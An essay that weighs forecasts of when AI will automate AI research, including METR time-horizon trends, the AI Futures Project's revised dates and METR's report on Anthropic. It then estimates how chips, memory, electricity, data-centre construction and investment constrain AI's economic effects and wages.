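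The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023); 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024); three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025); and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

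In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project assumed that an Automated Coder, which could replace an AI company's software engineers, would need a time horizon of about one working year at 80 percent success. The best model at the time managed about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about nine times. That would take three years, until early 2029, if it doubles every four months, or more than five years, until mid-2031, if it doubles every seven.

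The forecast arrival date depends much less on the target horizon than on the doubling time. Returning to Kokotajlo's earlier target of a three-year horizon would add only about six months. The AI Futures model also lets the doublings speed up as AI nears the milestone, and people disagree strongly about how much they will.

Time-horizon estimates are becoming less precise. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could bound the estimate from above. That interval is nearly four doublings wide, enough to move a forecast by more than a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The AI Futures Project is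 also unsure whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

For that reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other trends in August. The three favour coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple form of the method needs three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone.

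The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing. Today that quantity is 1, and at the milestone it would be 19. The calculation is

months to go = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21.

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. All three inputs are uncertain, so it helps to change them one at a time.

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
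|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, not 2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |
| The milestone needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | September 2028 |

The 1.2 is the top of the range METR measured in a study of programmers. METR thinks that range is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The 4 is the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The two figures describe very different workplaces, but swapping one for the other moves the arrival date by less than two years. The doubling time affects the date more because it multiplies everything else.

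The evidence on doubling time also comes mostly from surveys. Anthropic employees' answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues adjusted this to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five in deference to other researchers. They accept that employees probably overstate the benefit, but a constant exaggeration would have little effect on the growth rate. To distort it much, the exaggeration would have to grow with every model, which is possible in a company excited about its own products.

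Forecasters using the revenue method fit a curve linking the capability of the leading company's models to its yearly revenue, guess the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder, and extend the curve to that point. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Customers' payments are harder to inflate than survey answers. But revenue also rises when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers, and nobody knows from experience what a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

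For Kokotajlo, the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less encouraging because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The group tried to choose them without looking at the results, but acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices.

### Expert judgement

The oldest forecasting method is to ask people. A survey defines an event, collects a date or a probability from each respondent, and reports the median. Respondents can allow for things that trend lines leave out, such as a shortage of training data. But their answers depend heavily on the wording. In the survey of AI researchers, two differently worded questions produced answers nearly 70 years apart.

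A clearly worded forecasting question can still be hard to settle. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts how likely a sudden acceleration in AI progress was. No single test can compare models of very different ability, so the question referred to a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Nobody can settle the question without convening that panel.

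Modellers also use judgement to adjust their own results. Brendan Halstead's August model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60 percent because the model might have missed something.

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (October 2026), which would be between late 2028 and late 2029. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. In November 2026 Shane Legg, another co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, as Digg reported. Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things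 people can typically do.

Much of the difference between the two men's forecasts comes from these definitions. Legg's agent has to match an ordinary person, which is easier than matching skilled humans, as the definition of AGI used here requires. Hassabis's test is one that few skilled humans could pass. A system could therefore meet Legg's definition in 2027 and still fail Hassabis's test. Both men know about models that the public hasn't seen, and both help to run a company that benefits when people believe AGI is close.

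### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough to show which evidence changes them. The table gives the median dates of Eli Lifland and of Kokotajlo, whose dates are usually the earliest.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
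| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April the forecasts changed mainly because of the time horizon. METR had revised its measurements, and new models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the target from three years to one, simply because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. The AI Futures Project also cited the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

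August's changes were smaller and came mostly from the new methods. The forecasters also compared events with their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. Their forecasts remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

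The November row understates the change because its milestone is harder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland had not expected the easier Automated Coder until 2030, so moving the harder milestone to 2027 brought the forecast forward by more than two years in under three months. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic.

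### What METR found at Anthropic

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up in the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number.

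Attributing the speed-up to AI is a harder step. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, drawing on internal data and about 15 interviews, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Employees using the newest internal model estimated that they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI, but METR gave those estimates very little weight. They were quick responses to informal polls, and even if each person worked 12 times as fast, the company would not make discoveries 12 times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, chips and one another.

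Outsiders can check only part of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

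METR said its figure could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

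The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that doesn't depend on automated research. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited AI agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores show no such jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning models a year later.

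The explanation fits the timing well, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, possibly because recent training hasn't concentrated on that kind of work. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since money also pays for experiments, staff and data.

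The next year should help distinguish these explanations. A delayed gain from reasoning training would keep Anthropic at a steady pace about twice the old one, whereas the pace should keep rising as the models improve if AI is doing the work.

### From METR's report to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Under their August model, a speed-up that large was very unlikely. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the chance of one by November was less than 4 percent.

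They then estimated the date in several ways. The simplest assumes that AI's research taste, meaning its skill in choosing which experiments to run, keeps improving at its recent pace, and gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI already does gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. They also used their old model, keeping only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027.

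That last date is the least reliable. It comes from the few percent of runs in which AI improved very fast, and if the model's structure is wrong, those runs may be flukes. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had failed and reached no strong conclusion. The other methods are less fragile, but they rely on data from one company, much of it reported by the company's own staff.

The group now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and its members give a 35 to 65 percent chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. That system would more than meet the definition of AGI used here.

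Like the August dates, these assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they are not forecasts of what will happen. The group wants companies to pause or slow down, which would make its dates wrong. A 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to push such a system past the end of 2027 would lower the group's 35 to 65 percent to about 25 to 45 percent. The chance of a slowdown isn't negligible, since The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

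### OpenAI's pretraining record

Later in November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's code that the models had not trained on. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss, given as log-perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing major mathematical results. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent.

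Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted METR's trend lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the new pace, compared with roughly three years at the old one.

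A sevenfold change in loss does not mean a sevenfold change in AI progress, however, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. The old loss trend was flat partly because OpenAI was making gains that loss doesn't measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, raises the same limitation.

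The cause of the drop is also disputed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI did change how its models split text into pieces during the period, and the test sample is small.

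If gw is right that OpenAI has been working through a backlog of old ideas, the loss should fall more slowly once those ideas run out. Pachocki thinks AI could instead bring an avalanche of new ones as early as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The abilities that models gained as the loss fell are better evidence for short timelines than the speed of the fall.

### Reasons to expect a later date

AI still does much worse on real work than its benchmark scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its employees' work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In research tasks the models reused existing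 ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Those failings are evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving next year, since much of a good researcher's work is choosing problems and recognising important results. But Epoch AI's standard was high and rested on one small organisation's judgement of its own work, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. An average of 82 percent also leaves a smaller gap than "no task" suggests.

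OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows a similar gap. It estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. So an agent's time horizon on OpenAI's real work was probably two or three hours in October, though METR's benchmark had already put a February model's at 12 hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

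Naam uses similar data to argue that the time horizon for real work is shorter than benchmarks suggest and is also growing more slowly. At 80 percent success, the tasks that AI handles inside companies are about nine minutes long at Google and, after an adjustment in AI's favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A fixed 33-fold gap would push forecast dates back by only about 20 months, because it equals about five doublings at four months each. But if the gap keeps widening every month, as Naam claims it does now, the time-horizon method will give dates that are much too early, whatever target the forecaster picks.

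Some forecasters started with later dates. METR's simpler, eight-parameter model puts 99 percent automation of AI research at about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt put the median date of an Automated Coder four years away in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The wait would shrink to perhaps 1.3 years, Greenblatt wrote, if Anthropic's AI really were as useful as having its staff work four times as fast, which seemed very unlikely at the time. Both forecasts came before METR's November report, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. People who relied on these later dates therefore have a reason to bring them forward, though not all the way to 2027, given the evidence from real work.

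### What a five-year delay is worth

The disagreement over dates matters for output because growth compounds. The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Imagine an economy that grows 2 percent a year until AGI arrives and 5 percent a year from then on. Now imagine a second economy, identical except that AGI arrives five years later. For those five years the first grows at 5 percent and the second at 2 percent, and afterwards they grow at the same rate. The first therefore stays ahead by a constant proportion:

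(1.05 ÷ 1.02)⁵ = 1.16, or 16 percent.

If growth rises to 15 percent instead, the lead is 82 percent, since (1.15 ÷ 1.02)⁵ = 1.82. Each year of delay costs about 3 percent of GDP in the slower case and 13 percent in the faster one.

Without AI, the American economy would produce $33.5 trillion in 2030. If AGI arrived that year and raised growth to 5 percent, output in 2035 would be $42.8 trillion. With 15 percent growth, it would be $67.4 trillion. If AGI were just arriving in 2035, output that year would be $37.0 trillion. AGI's effect on growth therefore matters more than a five-year difference in its arrival, at least for output in 2035.

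The same arithmetic converts the forecasters' uncertainty into differences in GDP, assuming that AGI follows the Automated Coder by the same interval whenever the Automated Coder arrives, and that growth then rises to 5 percent. Kokotajlo's August range is a little over three years wide, and GDP would be about 10 percent higher if the Automated Coder arrived at the early end rather than the late end. Lifland's range is 43 years wide, and arrival at the early end would make GDP 3.5 times as high.

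Growth would not jump on the day AGI arrived, because businesses would take time to adopt it. This lag does not affect the lead if it is equally long in both economies. But businesses and regulators might be less prepared for an early AGI. If it took two years longer than a later one to affect growth, the real head start would be three years, and the leads would shrink to 9 percent and 43 percent.

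The lead is also permanent only if the higher growth is permanent. If tasks that AI can't do limited output to 2.7 times what it would have been without AGI, an economy growing 15 percent a year would reach that limit about eight years after AGI arrived. The early economy would keep its 82 percent lead for roughly three years after the other economy got AGI, then lose all of it over the next five.

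## How fast chips, data centres and power can be built

An AGI that arrived at the end of 2027 would have to run mostly on chips and in data centres that companies have already ordered. Companies need compute to train an AGI as well as to run it, so a slow build-out could reduce the economic gains both by delaying AGI and by limiting how much of it anyone could use.

### Compute for training

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If AGI needed a run 100 times as large as today's biggest, a figure chosen only for illustration, reaching that size would take 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth, 5 years at 2.5-fold and more than 11 years at 1.5-fold.

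The computing power used by the largest training runs probably can't keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both trends continued and training runs stayed the same length, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips would double every year. A run that used 2 percent of them today would need 64 percent in five years.

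Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given result requires. Genewein and colleagues put that reduction at about threefold a year, a rate they call conservative. At that rate, the three waits in the example shrink to 1.7, 2.3 and 3.1 years, so slow hardware looks much less important. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts research as a separate use of leading developers' compute, alongside training and inference. A chip shortage would therefore slow progress in algorithms too, and the true delay would be somewhere between these waits and the original ones.

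### Compute for AI workers

Once an AGI exists, the number of copies that can work at the same time is

AI workers = chips in use × speed of each chip ÷ compute per human-equivalent worker.

The number of AI workers that could run at once is the computing power available for inference divided by the computing power each needs to do a skilled person's work at a skilled person's pace. Nobody knows the second figure, because the system doesn't exist yet. If companies set aside 5 million chips for AGI and each AI worker needed one chip, there would be 5 million AI workers. Running 168 hours a week, they would replace about 21 million people working 40-hour weeks. If each needed ten chips, they would replace only 2.1 million.

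The growth in the number of AI workers is easier to estimate than the number itself. If the chips in use double every nine months, the number of AI workers rises 16-fold over three years. If the chips in use grow 1.5-fold a year, it rises only 3.4-fold. Threefold yearly gains from better algorithms would multiply both results by 27, to about 430 and 90, or less if more capable systems need more compute. The fast build-out would still provide almost five times as many workers as the slow one.

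Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has started to measure something close to this ratio. Its test replays the work of real coding agents on a set of chips and counts how many agents the chips can run at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt. The measure is useful where electricity is scarcer than chips, though a coding agent isn't equivalent to a human worker.

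### Chip sales and the installed stock

The formula depends on the number of chips in use, but most of the news is about chips sold. When sales have been growing fast, most of the chips in use are new, and their number keeps growing for years even if sales stop rising. The table below starts from sales that have been doubling every nine months and ignores chips that wear out. It assumes that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the long-run rate of hardware improvement that Genewein and colleagues use.

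| What happens over the next three years | Quarterly sales of compute at the end | Installed stock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keep doubling every nine months | 16 times today's | 16 times today's |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 3.4 times | 6 times |
| Spending halves at once, then stays flat | 1.7 times | 3.5 times |
| Sales stop | none | the same as today |

So the slow case in the example, with 3.4 times as many chips in use, is roughly what would happen if companies immediately halved their spending.

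The current figures are much closer to the top row. Doubling every nine months is 2.5-fold growth a year, well below the roughly sixfold growth in sales of compute in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Individual products can grow faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and more powerful models accounted for the rest of the increase.

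Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Nvidia first shipped the H100 in 2022. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add about 23 million during 2026.

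Growth in raw computing power also understates growth in the capacity to run agents, which depends on chips' memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI estimated that in the year to November, the stock of compute grew 2.6-fold and its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. If the 4.6-fold rate lasted three years, that capacity would rise almost 100-fold.

The largest AI data centres have grown faster than the total stock of AI computing power. In August 2024, the largest had the computing power of 80,000 H100s. That record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest is now Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, with the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. Large single sites matter more for training than for inference, because a training run needs many chips in constant communication, while copies of a finished model can run in different buildings.

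### Packaging and memory

An AI chip is a package of several parts. The logic die, a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several side by side. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the dies feed them data. The dies and memory sit on an interposer, a base with thousands of tiny wires that connect them. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

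These packages are hard to assemble, and the risk of failure rises with their size. One faulty connection can waste every expensive part in the package. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, plans to offer packages 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026 and 14 times in 2028. Larger packages would let it ship more compute without assembling more packages, but only if it keeps the failure rate down.

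Memory is already scarce enough to affect people who never use AI. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent. Buyers of AI hardware can outbid phone makers, so the shortage has so far raised prices elsewhere more than it has stopped data centres. A full account of the AI boom's effect on output should subtract the phones and computers that people no longer buy because of it.

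The shortage matters most for inference. The chip mainly does arithmetic when a model processes a request, but to generate the answer it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again and again, and much of its arithmetic capacity may sit idle. Agents that work through long documents or histories need the most memory. Epoch AI has warned that a "compute crunch" is likely for this kind of work if trends continue. The crunch would raise the price of the best models, and everyday users would move to smaller ones, which would also be improving quickly.

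### Electricity and construction

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice as much as now, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The IEA says that grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging limit construction. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers won't build all of them.

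It isn't clear whether this is enough electricity for compute to keep growing at its recent rate. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, Enlit World reported in April, so AI's share of the increase is roughly 390 terawatt-hours, or 44 gigawatts of continuous power. Adding that to the 10 gigawatts that AI chips needed in January gives about five times as much power in five years. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be almost 100 times as large by then, so compute per watt would have to rise about 18-fold.

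The largest sites offer a rough guide to how fast compute per watt can rise. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their computing power has doubled every seven months and their electrical power every ten, which implies that compute per watt has risen about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the electricity the IEA projects would support compute growth of about twofold a year, which would be a real slowdown. Nvidia claims that its newest design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous one. If customers get anything close to that, electricity will be less of a limit.

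Some companies hope to avoid the grid. SpaceX says in its share-sale filing that it aims to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity into orbit every year, with the first launches as early as 2028. That is about ten times the power that all the world's AI chips needed in January. I wouldn't count on SpaceX reaching this goal in any forecast for this decade.

Even when money, chips and power are available, the fastest builders take a little under two years to turn empty land into a working data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one site in Inner Mongolia through satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and a building already under construction in August 2026 should open in early 2028. If AGI arrived unexpectedly, developers could move chips from other work at once, but they would need about two years to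 add much new capacity. AI workers would therefore be scarce and expensive for a time after an early arrival.

A data centre needs chips, memory, a grid connection and a building, and the one that comes last determines when it opens. Relieving one shortage may therefore only leave the project waiting for another.

### Who pays for it

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five companies' capital spending from company filings and forecasts.

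| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP | Compared with US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The percentages are approximate because they compare worldwide spending with the American economy. No company has published guidance for 2027, and the last row is the economists' own estimate from contracts and leases.

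Most forecasts of AI's effect on output start with what AI can do. Wachter and Wachter start with what companies spend, and ask how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to break even. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the 2022 spending was just enough to replace worn-out equipment. The companies therefore had 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment before the boom. In their model, if AI becomes B times as productive, the companies want B times as much equipment. They buy it in the first year, while also replacing what wore out, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 would then be

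620 × (0.25 + B − 1 + 0.75 × B) = $2,452 billion,

which gives B = 2.7. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, B would be 2.4.

Even a 2.7-fold productivity gain adds only about 5 percent to GDP, because the AI sector was about 3 percent of the economy before the boom. Larger effects require further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump in each of 2029 and 2030. In their "singularity" scenario, both jumps occur and output remains finite.

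| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra GDP | AI equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | $1.8 trillion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | $4.7 trillion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | $12.8 trillion |

Wachter and Wachter chose probabilities of 50 percent to express the most uncertainty, not as estimates. Their model also leaves out the power grid, and including it changes how plausible the scenarios look. They assume that a gigawatt of data centre costs $12.5 billion, so the moderate scenario needs 141 gigawatts. But Epoch AI's figures for two real sites, one in Indiana and the one in Inner Mongolia, work out at $32 billion and $38 billion per gigawatt. At $35 billion, the moderate scenario needs about 50 gigawatts and the other two need about 136 and 365. The IEA's projection implies about 54 gigawatts for AI in 2030, which is enough for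 the moderate scenario but far too little for the others.

The 2.7 also reflects managers' beliefs, which could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the boom with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, when companies built far more than customers needed. They add that each company may be investing as if it will win most of the market, though at most one of the five can. But cautious managers might also be investing too little. I find the method most useful as a check on the companies' sincerity, because it shows that their spending only makes sense if they expect AI to become much more productive.

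### The autumn of 2026

Until recently the five companies could pay for most of this out of their own earnings. In June, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. In August, Epoch concluded from a case study of Anthropic's build-out that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

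Investors then became more doubtful. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

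On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. But its customers decided on those purchases before the worst of the fall in share prices. If finance is tightening, customers should lower their spending plans for 2027 before Nvidia's revenue is affected.

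If the five companies could no longer raise outside money, they could still spend roughly what they earn, which is close to what they spend now. The installed stock would then grow sixfold in three years instead of 16-fold, as in the second row of the earlier table. Growth could be slower still, because a company that expected weak demand would also cut spending it could afford, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors than these five do.

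Such a stop would delay both the arrival of AGI and its deployment. In the earlier example, AGI needs 100 times today's largest training run and algorithms improve threefold a year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, AGI arrives in 2.3 years, when the world has about eight times today's chips. If spending stays flat, AGI arrives about nine months later and the world needs another six months to accumulate as many chips, so deployment on the same scale comes about 15 months late.

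Companies short of money would also have to choose whether to use their chips for selling inference, which brings in cash, or for training new models, which uses it up. I therefore expect a funding stop would hurt training more. Others might benefit, since failed companies would sell their chips cheaply. The fibre from the 1990s was still useful many years after its owners went bankrupt, but AI chips lose most of their value in about four years, so this benefit would be brief.

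### Wages when machines are scarce

A slow build-out also changes who gains from AI. When many firms want to automate at once and machines are scarce, the firms bid up the rent on machines, and part of the gain goes to the machines' owners instead of to workers. Korinek and colleagues measure how easily the economy adds machines with the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the stock of capital rises when the rent on capital rises by 1 percent. Their main value is 3.

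The gain in productivity has to go to either workers or owners of capital. With a labour share of 60 percent, that means

0.6 × wage gain + 0.4 × rise in the rent on capital ≈ gain in TFP.

In the middle scenario, TFP rises by about 3.2 percent. If companies could build machines without limit at the usual return, the rent on capital wouldn't rise, workers would receive the whole gain, and wages would be 5.5 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. If the elasticity of capital supply is 3, the rent rises by 4.6 percent, which absorbs more than half of the gain. In the exact solution, wages rise by 1.9 percent.

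The table gives results from the full model, which includes unemployment, so its wage figures differ slightly from those above. All the table's results compare 2030 with an economy without AI.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, middle scenario | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Average wage, middle scenario | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| GDP, extreme scenario | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
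| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

Within each row, AI's abilities and the share of tasks firms use it on are constant. In the extreme scenario, the supply of capital alone changes GDP by 22 percentage points and determines whether the average wage rises by almost a third or falls by almost a tenth. Wages fall when AI takes over many tasks but saves little on each. Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula puts the break-even elasticity in the middle scenario at about 1.3.

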